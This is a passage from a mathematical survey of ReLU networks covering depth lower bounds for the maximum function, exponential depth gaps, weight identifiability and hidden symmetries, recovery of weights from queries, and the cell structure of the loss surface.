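The proof uses the polytope dictionary. With integer weights and k hidden layers, a network can compute the support function of a polytope P only if P + A = B for two polytopes A and B that we can build in k rounds, starting from points with integer coordinates. Each round takes convex hulls of pairs of polytopes and then Minkowski sums of the results. The normalised volume of a d-dimensional polytope, which is d! times its ordinary volume, is an integer whenever the corners have integer coordinates. It equals 1 for the simplex with corners 0, e₁, …, e_d.

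In the plane, one round gives zonotopes. A zonotope with integer corners splits into parallelograms whose areas are integers, so its normalised area is even. Adding the triangle Δ to a zonotope A gives

Vol(Δ + A) = Vol(Δ) + 2V(Δ, A) + Vol(A),

where V(Δ, A) is an integer called the mixed area. If A is the unit square, this is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. The result is odd for every zonotope A, because Vol(Δ) = 1 and the other two terms are even. Therefore Δ + A is never a zonotope, and one hidden layer with integer weights cannot compute MAX₃.

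In d dimensions, the mixed terms have coefficients C(d, 1), …, C(d, d − 1). When d is a power of a prime p, p divides all of them, so the volume of a sum equals the sum of the volumes up to multiples of p. For convex hulls, if p divides the normalised volume of every pᵏ⁻¹-dimensional face of both polytopes, it also divides that of every pᵏ-dimensional face of the convex hull of their union.

So after k layers, p divides the normalised volumes of A and B in dimension pᵏ. The simplex Δ of that dimension has normalised volume 1, so Δ + A = B would make 1 a multiple of p. Therefore k hidden layers with integer weights cannot compute the maximum of pᵏ + 1 numbers, and p = 2 gives the strongest bound.

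If the weights are fractions with a common denominator M, multiplying the network's output by Mᵏ⁺¹ gives a function that a network with integer weights can compute. The simplex grows by the same factor, and its normalised volume becomes a power of M. If p does not divide M, it does not divide this volume either, so the contradiction remains unless p divides M. For instance, the two-layer formula for MAX₅ contains a factor of ½, so the bound for p = 2 does not apply to it.

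### How precise must the weights be?

The bound ⌈log_p n⌉ is at most 2 only when n ≤ p², so in a two-layer network for MAX_n with rational weights, the common denominator of the weights must be divisible by every prime below √n. For n = 12, these primes are 2 and 3. For n = 10,000, they are the 25 primes below 100, whose product is about 2.3 × 10³⁶, a 121-bit number.

In general, as Brunck and colleagues point out, this requires about √n bits of precision, while their own networks need polynomially many bits in n. Their combinatorial proof divides by n!, which has all the required primes as factors. In their other proof, it is enough to divide by the numbers 2ᵏ − 1 for k up to n, because every odd prime p up to n divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1 by Fermat's little theorem.

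The two-layer theorem is compatible with the bound for fractions because the weights' common denominator has to grow with n. If N is fixed, no constant number of layers is enough for all n, even if the weights' denominators can be any power of N.

### Restrictions on signs and bends

Other lower bounds assume restrictions on the network's structure instead of its arithmetic. Brunck and colleagues cite a proof by Valerdi that input-convex networks, which limit the use of negative weights, need ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers for MAX_n. Monotone networks, which have no negative weights, cannot compute MAX₂. We can set their biases to zero, as in the earlier argument for homogeneous functions. Then no neuron switches on or off while both inputs are positive, so the network is linear there, but MAX₂ is not. The two-layer constructions avoid these limits because they subtract some maxima from others.

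Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025) studied braid-compatible networks, whose neurons can bend only where two of the inputs are equal. To compute the maximum of n inputs, the number of layers in these networks must grow at least as fast as log log n. This bound doesn't apply to the two-layer constructions because their neurons also bend elsewhere, and these additional bends cancel, as in the formula for MAX₅.

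### Exponential gaps between depths

Some CPWL functions require exponential width to compute exactly with two hidden layers, but whether MAX_N is one of them is unknown. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) constructs a CPWL function of d inputs that a network can compute with three hidden layers, whose widths are at most a constant times d⁴, then 2d, then 1. By the two-layer theorem, some network with two hidden layers also computes it. But any network with two hidden layers that equals the function when all inputs lie between −1 and 1 has at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d neurons in its first hidden layer, which is more than 10²⁷ for d = 100.

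The function has 2ᵈ⁻¹ special points where bends meet and end, as the three half-lines where max{0, x₁, x₂} bends do at the origin. No network with one hidden layer matches the function near such a point. If no first-layer neuron switched there, the first layer would be affine near the point, and we could merge it into the second to get a network with one hidden layer. Each special point must therefore lie on a hyperplane where some first-layer neuron switches. Safran moved the points slightly so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, so the first layer needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d neurons.

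He also proved an exponential gap for approximation. For every L ≥ 1 and d ≥ 2, there is a function of d inputs with the following properties:

- its values lie between 0 and 1, and its slope never exceeds 1;
- a network with L + 1 hidden layers and width at most a constant times d⁴ computes it exactly;
- every network with L hidden layers and width at most 2ᵈ/(2dL) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24.

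The error is averaged over inputs from a distribution chosen to prove the result, and the shallower network's weights can be any real numbers. Always outputting ½ gives an error of 1/12, so a network that is too narrow can at best halve that error. Before this result, exponential gaps between two fixed depths were known only when the shallower network had one hidden layer.

The construction starts with a ridge, σ(1 − |x₁|), and adds one hidden layer at a time. Each new layer places 2ᵈ small copies of the previous function in separate cubes, positioned so that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. If the first layer of a competing network has w neurons, they can switch in at most wd cubes. In the other cubes this layer is affine, so the network has one layer fewer with which to approximate the previous function. Repeating the argument L times shows that the error is at least

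(1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)ᴸ.

For w = 2ᵈ/(2dL), the second bracket is 1 − 1/(2L), and its L-th power is at least ½.

The inputs in this theorem are at least 2^(cLd³) from the origin, for some constant c > 0. Rescaling could bring them closer, but the function would then become exponentially steep. Safran left open whether the gap remains without such extreme scales. This is hard to settle because Vardi and Shamir had shown that, under some regularity conditions, proving an exponential gap between networks with three or more hidden layers and deeper ones would solve long-standing problems about threshold circuits, which are networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

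### Shallow copies need special weights

Depth also matters for a reason unrelated to width. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a network's parameters generic if they avoid certain exact coincidences, such as a product of weight matrices having unusually low rank. The set of non-generic parameters has volume zero.

They proved that, for most choices of depth and widths, there is an open set of parameters for which no shallower network with generic parameters, however wide, can compute the same function. The two-layer theorem, proved five months later, implies that each of these functions can be computed by some two-layer network. If the original network has three or more hidden layers, any two-layer network that computes the same function must have non-generic parameters.

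In a generic network, a neuron's bend changes direction only where it crosses the bend of a neuron in an earlier layer. So if one bend turns at a second and the second turns at a third, the three neurons must be in three different layers. A two-layer network can reproduce this pattern only if other bends cancel exactly.

The network σ(x₂) + σ(x₁ − σ(x₂)) for max{0, x₁, x₂} already relies on such a coincidence. Both terms bend along the right half of the x₁-axis, and these bends cancel only if the terms have the same weight. If we change the second term's weight from 1 to 1.01, the slope in the x₂ direction is 0 just below this half-line and −0.01 just above it, so the function has a slight extra bend there.

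Similarly, almost every small change to the weights of a two-layer copy makes its parameters generic, so the copy no longer equals the deep network. On any bounded set, it still approximates the deep network closely if the change is small enough. The result does not limit the width of non-generic copies, as Safran points out, so it complements his exponential bounds but does not imply them.

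## How do the weights place the pieces, and do the pieces determine the weights?

A neuron in the first hidden layer bends the network's function along a hyperplane. A neuron in a deeper layer bends it along a surface made of flat parts, which can change direction where it meets an earlier neuron's surface. The positions of these surfaces and the sizes of the bends often determine all the weights, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. In other networks, some weights can change without affecting the function.

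### The size of a bend

In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron contributes vσ(w·x + b) to the output. This term is 0 where the neuron is inactive and has gradient vw where it is active, so the gradient of the function changes by vw at the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so once we know the hyperplane, the size v‖w‖ determines the bend, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If several neurons share a hyperplane, the sizes of their bends add, regardless of which side each neuron is active on, and the bend disappears if the sum is zero.

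This size is the same along the whole hyperplane. Fu (2025), in *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a converse for networks without biases and with rational weights. If the size is constant along every full hyperplane that contains a bend of the function, counting as 0 wherever the function does not bend, then one hidden layer can compute the function.

For deeper networks, recall that the gradient on a region is the matrix A = Wₖ₊₁DₖWₖ⋯D₁W₁, where the diagonal matrices D record which neurons are on. Suppose we cross the boundary of neuron i in layer j at a point where no other neuron switches. Then A changes only because one diagonal entry of Dⱼ changes from 0 to 1. Subtracting the two versions of A gives the jump

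(Wₖ₊₁Dₖ⋯Dⱼ₊₁Wⱼ₊₁eᵢ)(eᵢᵀWⱼDⱼ₋₁⋯D₁W₁).

The first bracket adds up the routes from the neuron to the output, in the same way as the entries of A, and the second is the gradient of the number that the neuron receives. Grillo and Montúfar use this formula to get the size of the bend, which is the first bracket times the length of the second. With one hidden layer, the brackets are v and w.

### A network with ten pieces

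Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of width 2 and one output:

h₁ = σ(x₁), h₂ = σ(x₂),

u₁ = σ(h₁ + h₂ − 1), u₂ = σ(3 − h₁ − 2h₂),

f = u₁ − u₂.

Where both inputs are negative, f equals −3. The boundaries of u₁ and u₂ cut each of the other three quadrants into three pieces, with the following gradients.

| Second layer | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
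| only u₂ on | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| both on | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| only u₁ on | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The boundary of u₁ runs from the left along x₂ = 1 to (0, 1), follows the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1 to (1, 0), and then goes down along x₁ = 1. Such a boundary is called a bent hyperplane. The boundary of u₁ turns at (0, 1) because h₁ switches on there. To the left of x₁ = 0, the number that u₁ receives has gradient (0, 1). To the right, h₁ adds (1, 0), and the boundary must be perpendicular to the new gradient (1, 1). The boundary of u₂ has the same shape further out, with turns at (0, 3/2) and (3, 0).

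The bend along the line x₁ = 0 changes size as you move up the line. The first two columns of the table show a jump of (1, 0) where only u₂ is on, (2, 0) where both u₁ and u₂ are on, and (1, 0) again where only u₁ is on. The route from h₁ through u₁ contributes 1·1 = 1 and the route through u₂ contributes (−1)·(−1) = 1, so the jump doubles where both units are on.

These changes of size and the turns depend on each other. If we walk once anticlockwise around the point (0, 1), starting just below the diagonal, the gradient returns to its starting value, so the four jumps on the way must add up to zero. They are (1, 1), −(2, 0), −(0, 1) and (1, 0). If the boundary of u₁ continued straight through (0, 1), the bend along x₁ = 0 could not change size there.

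Grillo and Montúfar record this in a weighted polyhedral complex, which consists of the flat walls that make up the breakpoint set, each labelled with the signed size of its bend. For example, the diagonal wall of u₁ is labelled √2, and the sloping wall of u₂ is labelled −√5, negative because the graph bends downwards there. The labelled walls determine the function up to an added affine function.

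The crossings between boundaries also show the order of the layers. Where two boundaries cross in a generic network, if only one turns, its neuron is in the later layer. If neither turns, both neurons are in the same layer. Grillo and Montúfar record this in a dependency graph, which has an arrow from one neuron to another if the second neuron's boundary turns where it crosses the first's. In the example, arrows lead from h₁ and h₂ to both u₁ and u₂.

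### Reading the weights back

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) uses these facts in a procedure for recovering an unknown network. The procedure can obtain the network's output at any input but has no access to anything inside the network.

The program starts by looking for boundaries along long straight lines through input space. On such a line the network is a function of one variable, and the program repeatedly subdivides the line to find the points where the function's slope changes. Around each of these points, it tries many short segments in different directions and fits a hyperplane to the places where they hit the boundary.

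The program next finds which hyperplanes belong to the first layer. It picks points on each fitted hyperplane, far from where it started, and checks whether the function bends there too. In the example, the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 pass. The line x₂ = 1 fails because the function does not bend at (5, 1), so the line must come from a deeper neuron. The equation of a complete hyperplane gives the weights and bias of its first-layer neuron up to a common factor, whose sign is still unknown.

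To find the weights of a deeper neuron, the program follows its boundary to the places where it turns. Take u₁ at the point (0, 1). On the left, its boundary is horizontal, so the number it receives has a gradient proportional to (0, 1). We may take it to be exactly (0, 1), because rescaling a neuron does not change the function. On the right, the boundary is diagonal, so the gradient is c(1, 1) for some unknown c > 0. The two gradients can differ only by the contribution of h₁, which is its weight w times (1, 0):

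c(1, 1) − (0, 1) = w(1, 0).

The second coordinate gives c = 1, and the first then gives w = 1. The turn at (1, 0) gives the weight from h₂ in the same way, and the equation of the boundary gives the bias −1.

We still don't know whether the first neuron is σ(x₁) or σ(−x₁), since both have the boundary x₁ = 0. If it were σ(−x₁), it would be off for x₁ > 0, and the input to u₁ could not depend on x₁ there. But the boundary of u₁ is diagonal in that region, so the neuron is σ(x₁). The gradient of f jumps by (1, 1) across the diagonal, and the gradient of the input to u₁ is also (1, 1), so the output weight of u₁ is 1.

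In the last hidden layer, this procedure leaves open which side of its boundary each neuron is on. Grillo and Montúfar close this gap for generic networks. Reversing a neuron replaces σ(t) by σ(−t), which equals σ(t) − t, so the bend stays the same but an extra term −t appears. In the example, reversing both u₁ and u₂ would add 4 − 2h₁ − 3h₂ to the output, and reversing only one of them would change the function as well. The extra terms can cancel in special networks. For instance,

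σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) = σ(−x₁) + σ(−x₂) + σ(x₁ + x₂)

at every input, although all three neurons on the right face the opposite way.

Rolnick and Körding tested the procedure on random and trained networks, including some trained to classify MNIST digits. It recovered the first layer to high accuracy in networks with two or more hidden layers, and did the same for the second layer in networks with two, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights. The number of queries for the first layer grew roughly in proportion to its width. The procedure would fail if the network's owner added noise to the outputs.

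The proof that the procedure works assumes that the function bends wherever the activation pattern changes, and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons meet. If the boundaries never meet, there is no turn from which to calculate the weight between the two neurons.

### Symmetries, trivial and hidden

Two changes to the weights, called trivial symmetries, never affect the function of a ReLU network. We can reorder the neurons within a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. We can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c, because σ(ct) = cσ(t). Any other change that preserves the function is a hidden symmetry, a term from *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023).

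The table shows some simple causes. In the first two rows, h₁ and h₂ are outputs of an earlier layer, so they are never negative.

| Cause | Example | Changes with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron is never on | σ(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) | any small change to its weights and bias |
| A neuron is never off | vσ(h₁ + 2h₂ + b) + c, with b ≥ 0 | changes to b and c that keep vb + c fixed |
| Two neurons have the same boundary and face the same way | v₁σ(x) + v₂σ(x) | changes to v₁ and v₂ that keep v₁ + v₂ fixed |
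| Two connected neurons are never on together | σ(1 − 2σ(x) + wσ(x − 1)) | any change to w that keeps w ≤ 2 |

In the last row, σ(x − 1) is on only for x > 1. There, the outer neuron is off for every w ≤ 2, so its exact input does not matter. In the third row, if v₁ = −v₂, the two neurons cancel, and we can move their shared boundary anywhere without changing the function.

A less obvious symmetry comes from the way two layers fit together. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that a second layer can hide the position of a first-layer boundary. The following two networks compute the same function:

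σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1) and σ(σ(x₁ + 1) − σ(x₂) − 2).

At (3, 1), for example, the first gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the second gives 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. In general, we can replace σ(x₁) by σ(x₁ + t) and the outer bias −1 by −1 − t, for any t ≥ −1. Where the outer neuron is on, the shifted neuron is also on, so the two changes cancel. Everywhere else the outer neuron stays off. The boundary of the first-layer neuron can therefore move to any x₁ = −t ≤ 1 without changing the function, so we cannot determine its position from the function alone.

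Because this second layer has only one neuron, there is a third version, σ(σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(−x₂) − 1), whose first layer is oriented differently. No continuous path of trivial rescalings or sliding connects it to the other two.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete test for generic networks with two hidden layers whose first layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. The test uses only the signs of the weights and biases in the second layer. A hidden symmetry exists exactly if at least one of these conditions holds:

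- some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never on;
- some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is never off;
- there is one first-layer neuron from which all second-layer neurons have a positive weight, while all their other incoming weights and their biases are negative.

The third condition allows sliding. The network with ten pieces meets none of the three, since the signs for u₁ are +, +, − and those for u₂ are −, −, +. With these widths, the second layer has 64 possible sign combinations, and 34 rule out hidden symmetries. If all 64 are equally likely, about 53% of such networks have no hidden symmetries. For two hidden layers of width 10 and at least ten inputs, the share is at least 99%, by the bound of Gegenfurtner and colleagues.

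The test also leads to a fast algorithm for deciding whether two generic networks of this kind compute the same function. With three hidden layers, examining the layers in consecutive pairs is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which neither the first two layers nor the last two have a hidden symmetry on their own, but all three together do.

### How many directions change the function?

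The parameters of a network are identifiable if all other parameters that compute the same function with the same architecture differ from them only by trivial symmetries. A related quantity, the functional dimension, counts the independent directions in which small changes to the parameters can move the function. To calculate it at given parameters, we evaluate the network at a finite list of inputs and differentiate all the outputs with respect to all the parameters. The rank of the resulting matrix is the number of independent ways in which these outputs can change, and the functional dimension is the largest rank over all such lists. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest value over all its parameters.

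Each hidden neuron has one direction in which its parameters can be rescaled without changing the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The architecture of the ten-piece network has 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 parameters and four hidden neurons, so the bound is 11. We can also count these 11 degrees of freedom directly, since two numbers place each of the four hidden neurons' boundaries and the output layer adds two weights and a bias.

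At particular parameters, the functional dimension can be lower. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, showed that it varies over parameter space. Finkel and colleagues give an exact formula for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, provided that no two neurons share a hyperplane and none has all its incoming weights equal to zero. With n inputs, w neurons, m outputs and z neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero, it is

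w(n + m − 1) − (n − 1)z.

With two inputs, three neurons and one output, this is 6 if every outgoing weight is nonzero. If one is zero, it drops to 5, because turning that neuron's line has no effect.

### Which architectures have identifiable weights?

Rolnick and Körding proved that if two networks both satisfy their conditions and compute the same function, they differ only by trivial symmetries and possibly by reversals in the last hidden layer. But a network that violates the conditions might still compute the same function as one that satisfies them.

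According to Grillo and Montúfar, Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that identifiable weights exist for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, if those weights are compared only with other generic weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks that agree on a given set of inputs must have equivalent weights. In 2023, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick studied architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. They arranged the weights so that the boundaries of consecutive layers cross. Grillo and Montúfar point out that these crossings may still not be visible in the output, because all the neurons of a later layer may be off near them.

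Grillo and Montúfar then proved that identifiable weights exist for every architecture in which the input and all hidden layers have width at least two. These weights include a nonempty open set, and small enough changes to weights in that set leave them identifiable. The functional dimension of each such architecture is therefore exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons.

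The proof constructs the layers one at a time. Within a bounded region, the hyperplanes of each new layer are almost parallel and do not meet, but their counterparts in input space cross every boundary of the previous layer. At every input in the region, at least one neuron in the new layer is on, which keeps the earlier bends visible. Any other generic network with the same function must have the same labelled walls and the same dependency graph, so the recovery procedure returns the same weights for both.

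This leaves the non-generic weights, which could still produce the same function by coincidence. They fill fewer dimensions of parameter space, so the functions they produce also fill fewer dimensions. Grillo and Montúfar can therefore remove every choice of weights whose function also has a non-generic representation and still have an open set left.

Coincidences can even make it impossible to tell from the function which layer produces which bend. Grillo and Montúfar give the example min{0, max{x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂}}, which bends along three half-lines that meet at (1, 0). For each half-line, they construct a network whose first layer produces that bend and whose second layer produces the other two.

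The case of a layer with a single neuron remains open. All later layers depend only on the one number that neuron outputs, so their boundaries cannot cross each other in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable weights.

The theorem does not give the size of the open set. In experiments, Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random initial weights reach the full functional dimension. They used the same width for the input and all hidden layers and drew 5,000 networks for each architecture.

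| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Most of the random networks with five hidden layers had continuous hidden symmetries. The calculation cannot detect isolated alternative weight settings, such as those with reversed neurons. When Grigsby and colleagues kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with continuous hidden symmetries fell slightly.

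### Redundant weights without redundant neurons

Hidden symmetries can arise from a spare neuron, such as a dead neuron or one that can merge with another, but they don't require one. Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of networks that have continuous hidden symmetries even though no network obtained by narrowing the hidden layers can compute the same function.

Each of these networks has at least two outputs and two neurons in the last hidden layer that are never off. We write p and q for the values of these neurons and assume for simplicity that the first output uses p and the second uses q. We can replace the first neuron by one that computes p + q, which is also never off, and recover p as (p + q) − q in the output layer. More generally, we can multiply the vector (p, q) by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity and apply the inverse in the output layer. The matrix has four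 entries, which give four directions in which the weights can change without changing the function. Two of these directions only rescale the neurons, and the other two are hidden symmetries.

Grillo and Montúfar count dimensions to show that neither neuron is superfluous. The smallest architecture covered by their theorem has two inputs, hidden widths 2 and 4, and two outputs. It has 28 parameters and six hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 28 − 6 = 22. Networks with the hidden symmetry described above produce a family of functions with dimension 22 − 2 = 20. Removing a neuron from either hidden layer lowers the functional dimension to at most 18, so most functions in the family need all six neurons.

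### Flat directions in the loss

Any change of weights that preserves the function also preserves the loss on any dataset. This explains the curve vw = 1 of global minima for the network vσ(wx) in the first section, along which only the scale of the neuron changes. In a network with N hidden neurons, rescaling each neuron separately gives an N-dimensional surface of constant loss through every point where each hidden neuron has a nonzero bias or a nonzero incoming weight, so minima at such points are never isolated. The ten-piece network has two hidden layers of two neurons each, so for its architecture each such minimum belongs to a family with at least four dimensions. The neurons within the layers can be ordered in 2! · 2! = 4 ways, so reordering them produces up to three copies of the minimum elsewhere in parameter space.

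Hidden symmetries add further flat directions, but only at some parameter settings. In the sliding example, the loss is constant along an entire half-line in the biases. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues also found functions whose functional dimension differs between the parameter settings that compute them, so the loss can be flat in more directions at one setting than at another that computes the same function. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why training tends to find simple functions, if stochastic gradient descent tends to reach flat minima.

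Rescaling also restricts how training moves across the surface. Consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v, rescaling moves the parameters in the direction (w, b, −v). The loss does not change in this direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to it, and therefore

‖w‖² + b² − ‖v‖²

stays constant throughout training. For vσ(wx) with the single data point (1, 1), gradient flow that starts at v = 2 and w = 1 must keep v² − w² = 3, so it ends at about v = 1.82 and w = 0.55. Of all the points on the curve vw = 1, the starting point has selected this one.

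Gegenfurtner and colleagues found similar conserved quantities for groups of neurons that are never off. These quantities stay constant as long as the signs of the neurons' weights do not change. They also showed that the sliding symmetry has no such conserved quantity, even though the loss is constant along it.

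## How do activation patterns divide the loss surface?

For fixed training data, activation patterns divide parameter space into cells. Within a cell, the same neurons are on at the same data points, and the squared loss is a polynomial in the weights. The loss surface is therefore smooth inside each cell and can have creases only where cells meet. With one hidden layer and one output, a local minimum inside a cell has the lowest loss in that cell, but other cells may contain points with much lower loss.

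### Where the boundaries lie

A first-layer neuron σ(w·x + b) switches between active and inactive at the data point xᵢ when w·xᵢ + b = 0. This equation describes a hyperplane in input space if w and b are fixed, or in the neuron's parameter space (w, b) if the data point is fixed. With m data points, there are m hyperplanes in parameter space, all through the origin, and they divide the space into sectors. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that each sector corresponds to one way an affine function can be positive at some data points and negative at the others.

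In deeper layers the boundaries are curved. For example, in the network σ(uσ(wx) − 1) at the data point x = 1, with w > 0, the outer neuron switches on or off where uw = 1, which is a hyperbola in the (u, w) plane.

Inside a cell, the output of a network with k hidden layers is a polynomial of degree k + 1, so the squared loss can have degree 2(k + 1), which is four for one hidden layer. If we train one layer and hold the others fixed, the output is affine in the trained weights, so the squared loss is convex within each cell. If that layer is the output layer, the activation patterns don't change, so the loss is convex everywhere.

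The polynomials of two neighbouring cells agree on their common boundary because the loss is continuous. Their derivatives along the boundary agree too, so only the gradient's component perpendicular to the boundary can jump. *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training* (2026) describes this jump at points where a single neuron switches at a single data point.

### Two neurons and two data points

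The smallest instructive case is a network with two neurons and no biases,

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁x) + v₂σ(w₂x),

with the data points (1, 1) and (−1, 1). A neuron with a positive input weight is on at x = 1 and off at x = −1, and a negative weight reverses this. The signs of w₁ and w₂ therefore determine the cell.

| Cell | f(1) | f(−1) | Lowest loss in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ > 0, w₂ < 0 | v₁w₁ | −v₂w₂ | 0 |
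| w₁ < 0, w₂ > 0 | v₂w₂ | −v₁w₁ | 0 |
| w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 | v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁ < 0, w₂ < 0 | 0 | −v₁w₁ − v₂w₂ | 1/2 |

If both weights are positive, the output at x = −1 is 0, and small changes to the parameters don't affect it. Every point in this cell with v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 1 is a spurious local minimum. These points form a three-dimensional valley in the four-dimensional parameter space, and the network computes σ(x) at all of them.

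Gradient descent stops in this valley because the gradient is zero there, but a path leads out without raising the loss. It starts at v₁ = v₂ = 1/2 and w₁ = w₂ = 1. Lowering w₂ to 0 while raising v₁ to 1, with v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ held at 1, keeps the loss at 1/2. Making w₂ negative then turns on the second neuron at x = −1, and the loss falls, reaching 0 at w₂ = −2, where the network computes |x|.

With N neurons there are 2ᴺ cells, and only the two in which all the input weights have the same sign are bad. For ten neurons, that is 2 cells out of 1,024.

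### How many cells are there?

In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) count the cells of a network with one hidden layer and prove that most have no spurious minima inside them if the layer is wide enough. Suppose first that the network has one input and its neurons have biases. Each of the m data points gives a line through the origin in the plane of pairs (w, b), and these lines divide the plane into 2m sectors. In each sector, the neuron is on for all the data points on one side of a threshold. Each neuron's sector can be set independently, so a layer of N neurons has (2m)ᴺ cells. For the three data points of the tent, at 0, 1/2 and 1, a layer of three neurons has 6³ = 216 cells, fewer than the 2⁹ = 512 conceivable patterns.

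The cells can differ greatly in size. Suppose we draw a neuron's weight and bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and all the data lie in the same range. By a formula of Karhadkar and colleagues, the probability that the neuron switches between two neighbouring data points is a quarter of the distance between them, so few parameter settings separate two points that lie very close together. For the tent data, this probability is 1/8 for each of the two gaps. The neuron is on at all three points with probability 3/8 and off at all three with the same probability.

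With n inputs, suppose that no n + 1 data points lie on a common hyperplane and that m is greater than n. Each neuron then has

2[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + ⋯ + C(m − 1, n)]

sectors, and the number of cells is the N-th power of this. Ten points in the plane give 92 sectors per neuron, out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. All 2ᵐ patterns occur only if m is at most n + 1, so when there are many more data points than inputs, nearly all conceivable patterns are impossible.

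The number of cells is the same for all data sets in general position, but which patterns are possible depends on the data. For neurons without biases, Karhadkar and colleagues describe the possible patterns using the zonotope formed from the segments that join 0 to each data point. A neuron can be on at exactly the data points in a set S if and only if the sum of the points in S is a corner of the zonotope. This is because, for a given w, the point p of the zonotope that maximizes w·p is the sum of all data points with w·xⱼ > 0. In the two-point example, the zonotope is the interval from −1 to 1. Its corners are the two data points, so a neuron can be on at either one alone. The empty set and the full set both have sum 0, which is not a corner. To include biases, we append a coordinate 1 to every data point.

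### Fans and varieties

Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, extend this picture from single neurons to general CPWL functions. They write the function as a difference of two maxima of affine functions and use the slopes and constants of those affine functions as parameters, instead of the weights of a network. The activation pattern now records which affine function is largest at each data point. Two of them, a₁ + s₁·x and a₂ + s₂·x, tie at a data point p when

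(a₁ − a₂) + (s₁ − s₂)·p = 0.

This equation is linear in the parameters, so all the boundaries are flat. The cells are cones that together form the activation fan. Each cell corresponds to a corner of a polytope, just as each of a neuron's sectors corresponds to a corner of a zonotope. The functions that a fixed ReLU architecture can compute form a subset of this parameter space, and this subset can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities.

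Brandenburg and colleagues use the fan to study classification, where the sign of the function gives the predicted class and the loss is the number of wrong predictions. If the classifier is affine and some hyperplane separates the classes, we can move from any cell to the cell with no errors through neighbouring cells, with fewer errors after each step. For CPWL classifiers, the set of parameters with at most a given number of errors can be disconnected. So even though the boundaries are flat, there may be no path to the best parameters along which the number of errors never rises.

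The cell also restricts which outputs the network can produce. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. In some cells, the same single neuron is on at two data points and the other is off at both. Both output vectors are then multiples of that neuron's outgoing weights. If they are (y₁₁, y₂₁) and (y₁₂, y₂₂), then

y₁₁y₂₂ − y₁₂y₂₁ = 0,

so no weights in such a cell produce the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Alexandr and Montúfar study equations of this kind. A ReLU pattern variety is the solution set of the equations that hold between a network's matrices A on different activation regions.

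Finkel and colleagues found a complete list of these equations for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, provided that every neuron has a nonzero input weight and no two neurons share a hyperplane. Crossing a given neuron's hyperplane changes the matrix by the same amount wherever the crossing happens. Each such change has rank at most one, and each matrix is the sum of the changes for the neurons that are on. The equations leave out the inequalities that define the cells, so a solution may not correspond to any weights that produce the required patterns.

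With a single output, each matrix has only one row, so the rank condition always holds. Only linear equations remain, so convex optimisation can find the lowest loss in a cell.

### Minima inside a cell

Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1*, proved that every local minimum inside a cell is a global minimum within that cell. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of any width and a single output without a bias. It holds for any data and any loss that is a differentiable convex function of the output, such as the squared error.

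The proof replaces each neuron's output weight vⱼ and input weights wⱼ (including the bias) with their product rⱼ = vⱼwⱼ. Within a cell, the output at a data point xᵢ is the sum of rⱼ·xᵢ over the neurons active at that point. The loss is therefore convex in the rⱼ, so it is enough to show that its gradient with respect to each rⱼ is zero at a local minimum.

The derivative with respect to wⱼ is vⱼ times the gradient with respect to rⱼ. At a local minimum this derivative is zero, so if vⱼ ≠ 0, the gradient is zero too. If vⱼ = 0, small changes to wⱼ don't affect the loss, so the resulting points are also local minima. At each of them the derivative with respect to vⱼ is zero, so the gradient with respect to rⱼ is perpendicular to the changed wⱼ. Since we can change wⱼ in every direction, the gradient must be zero.

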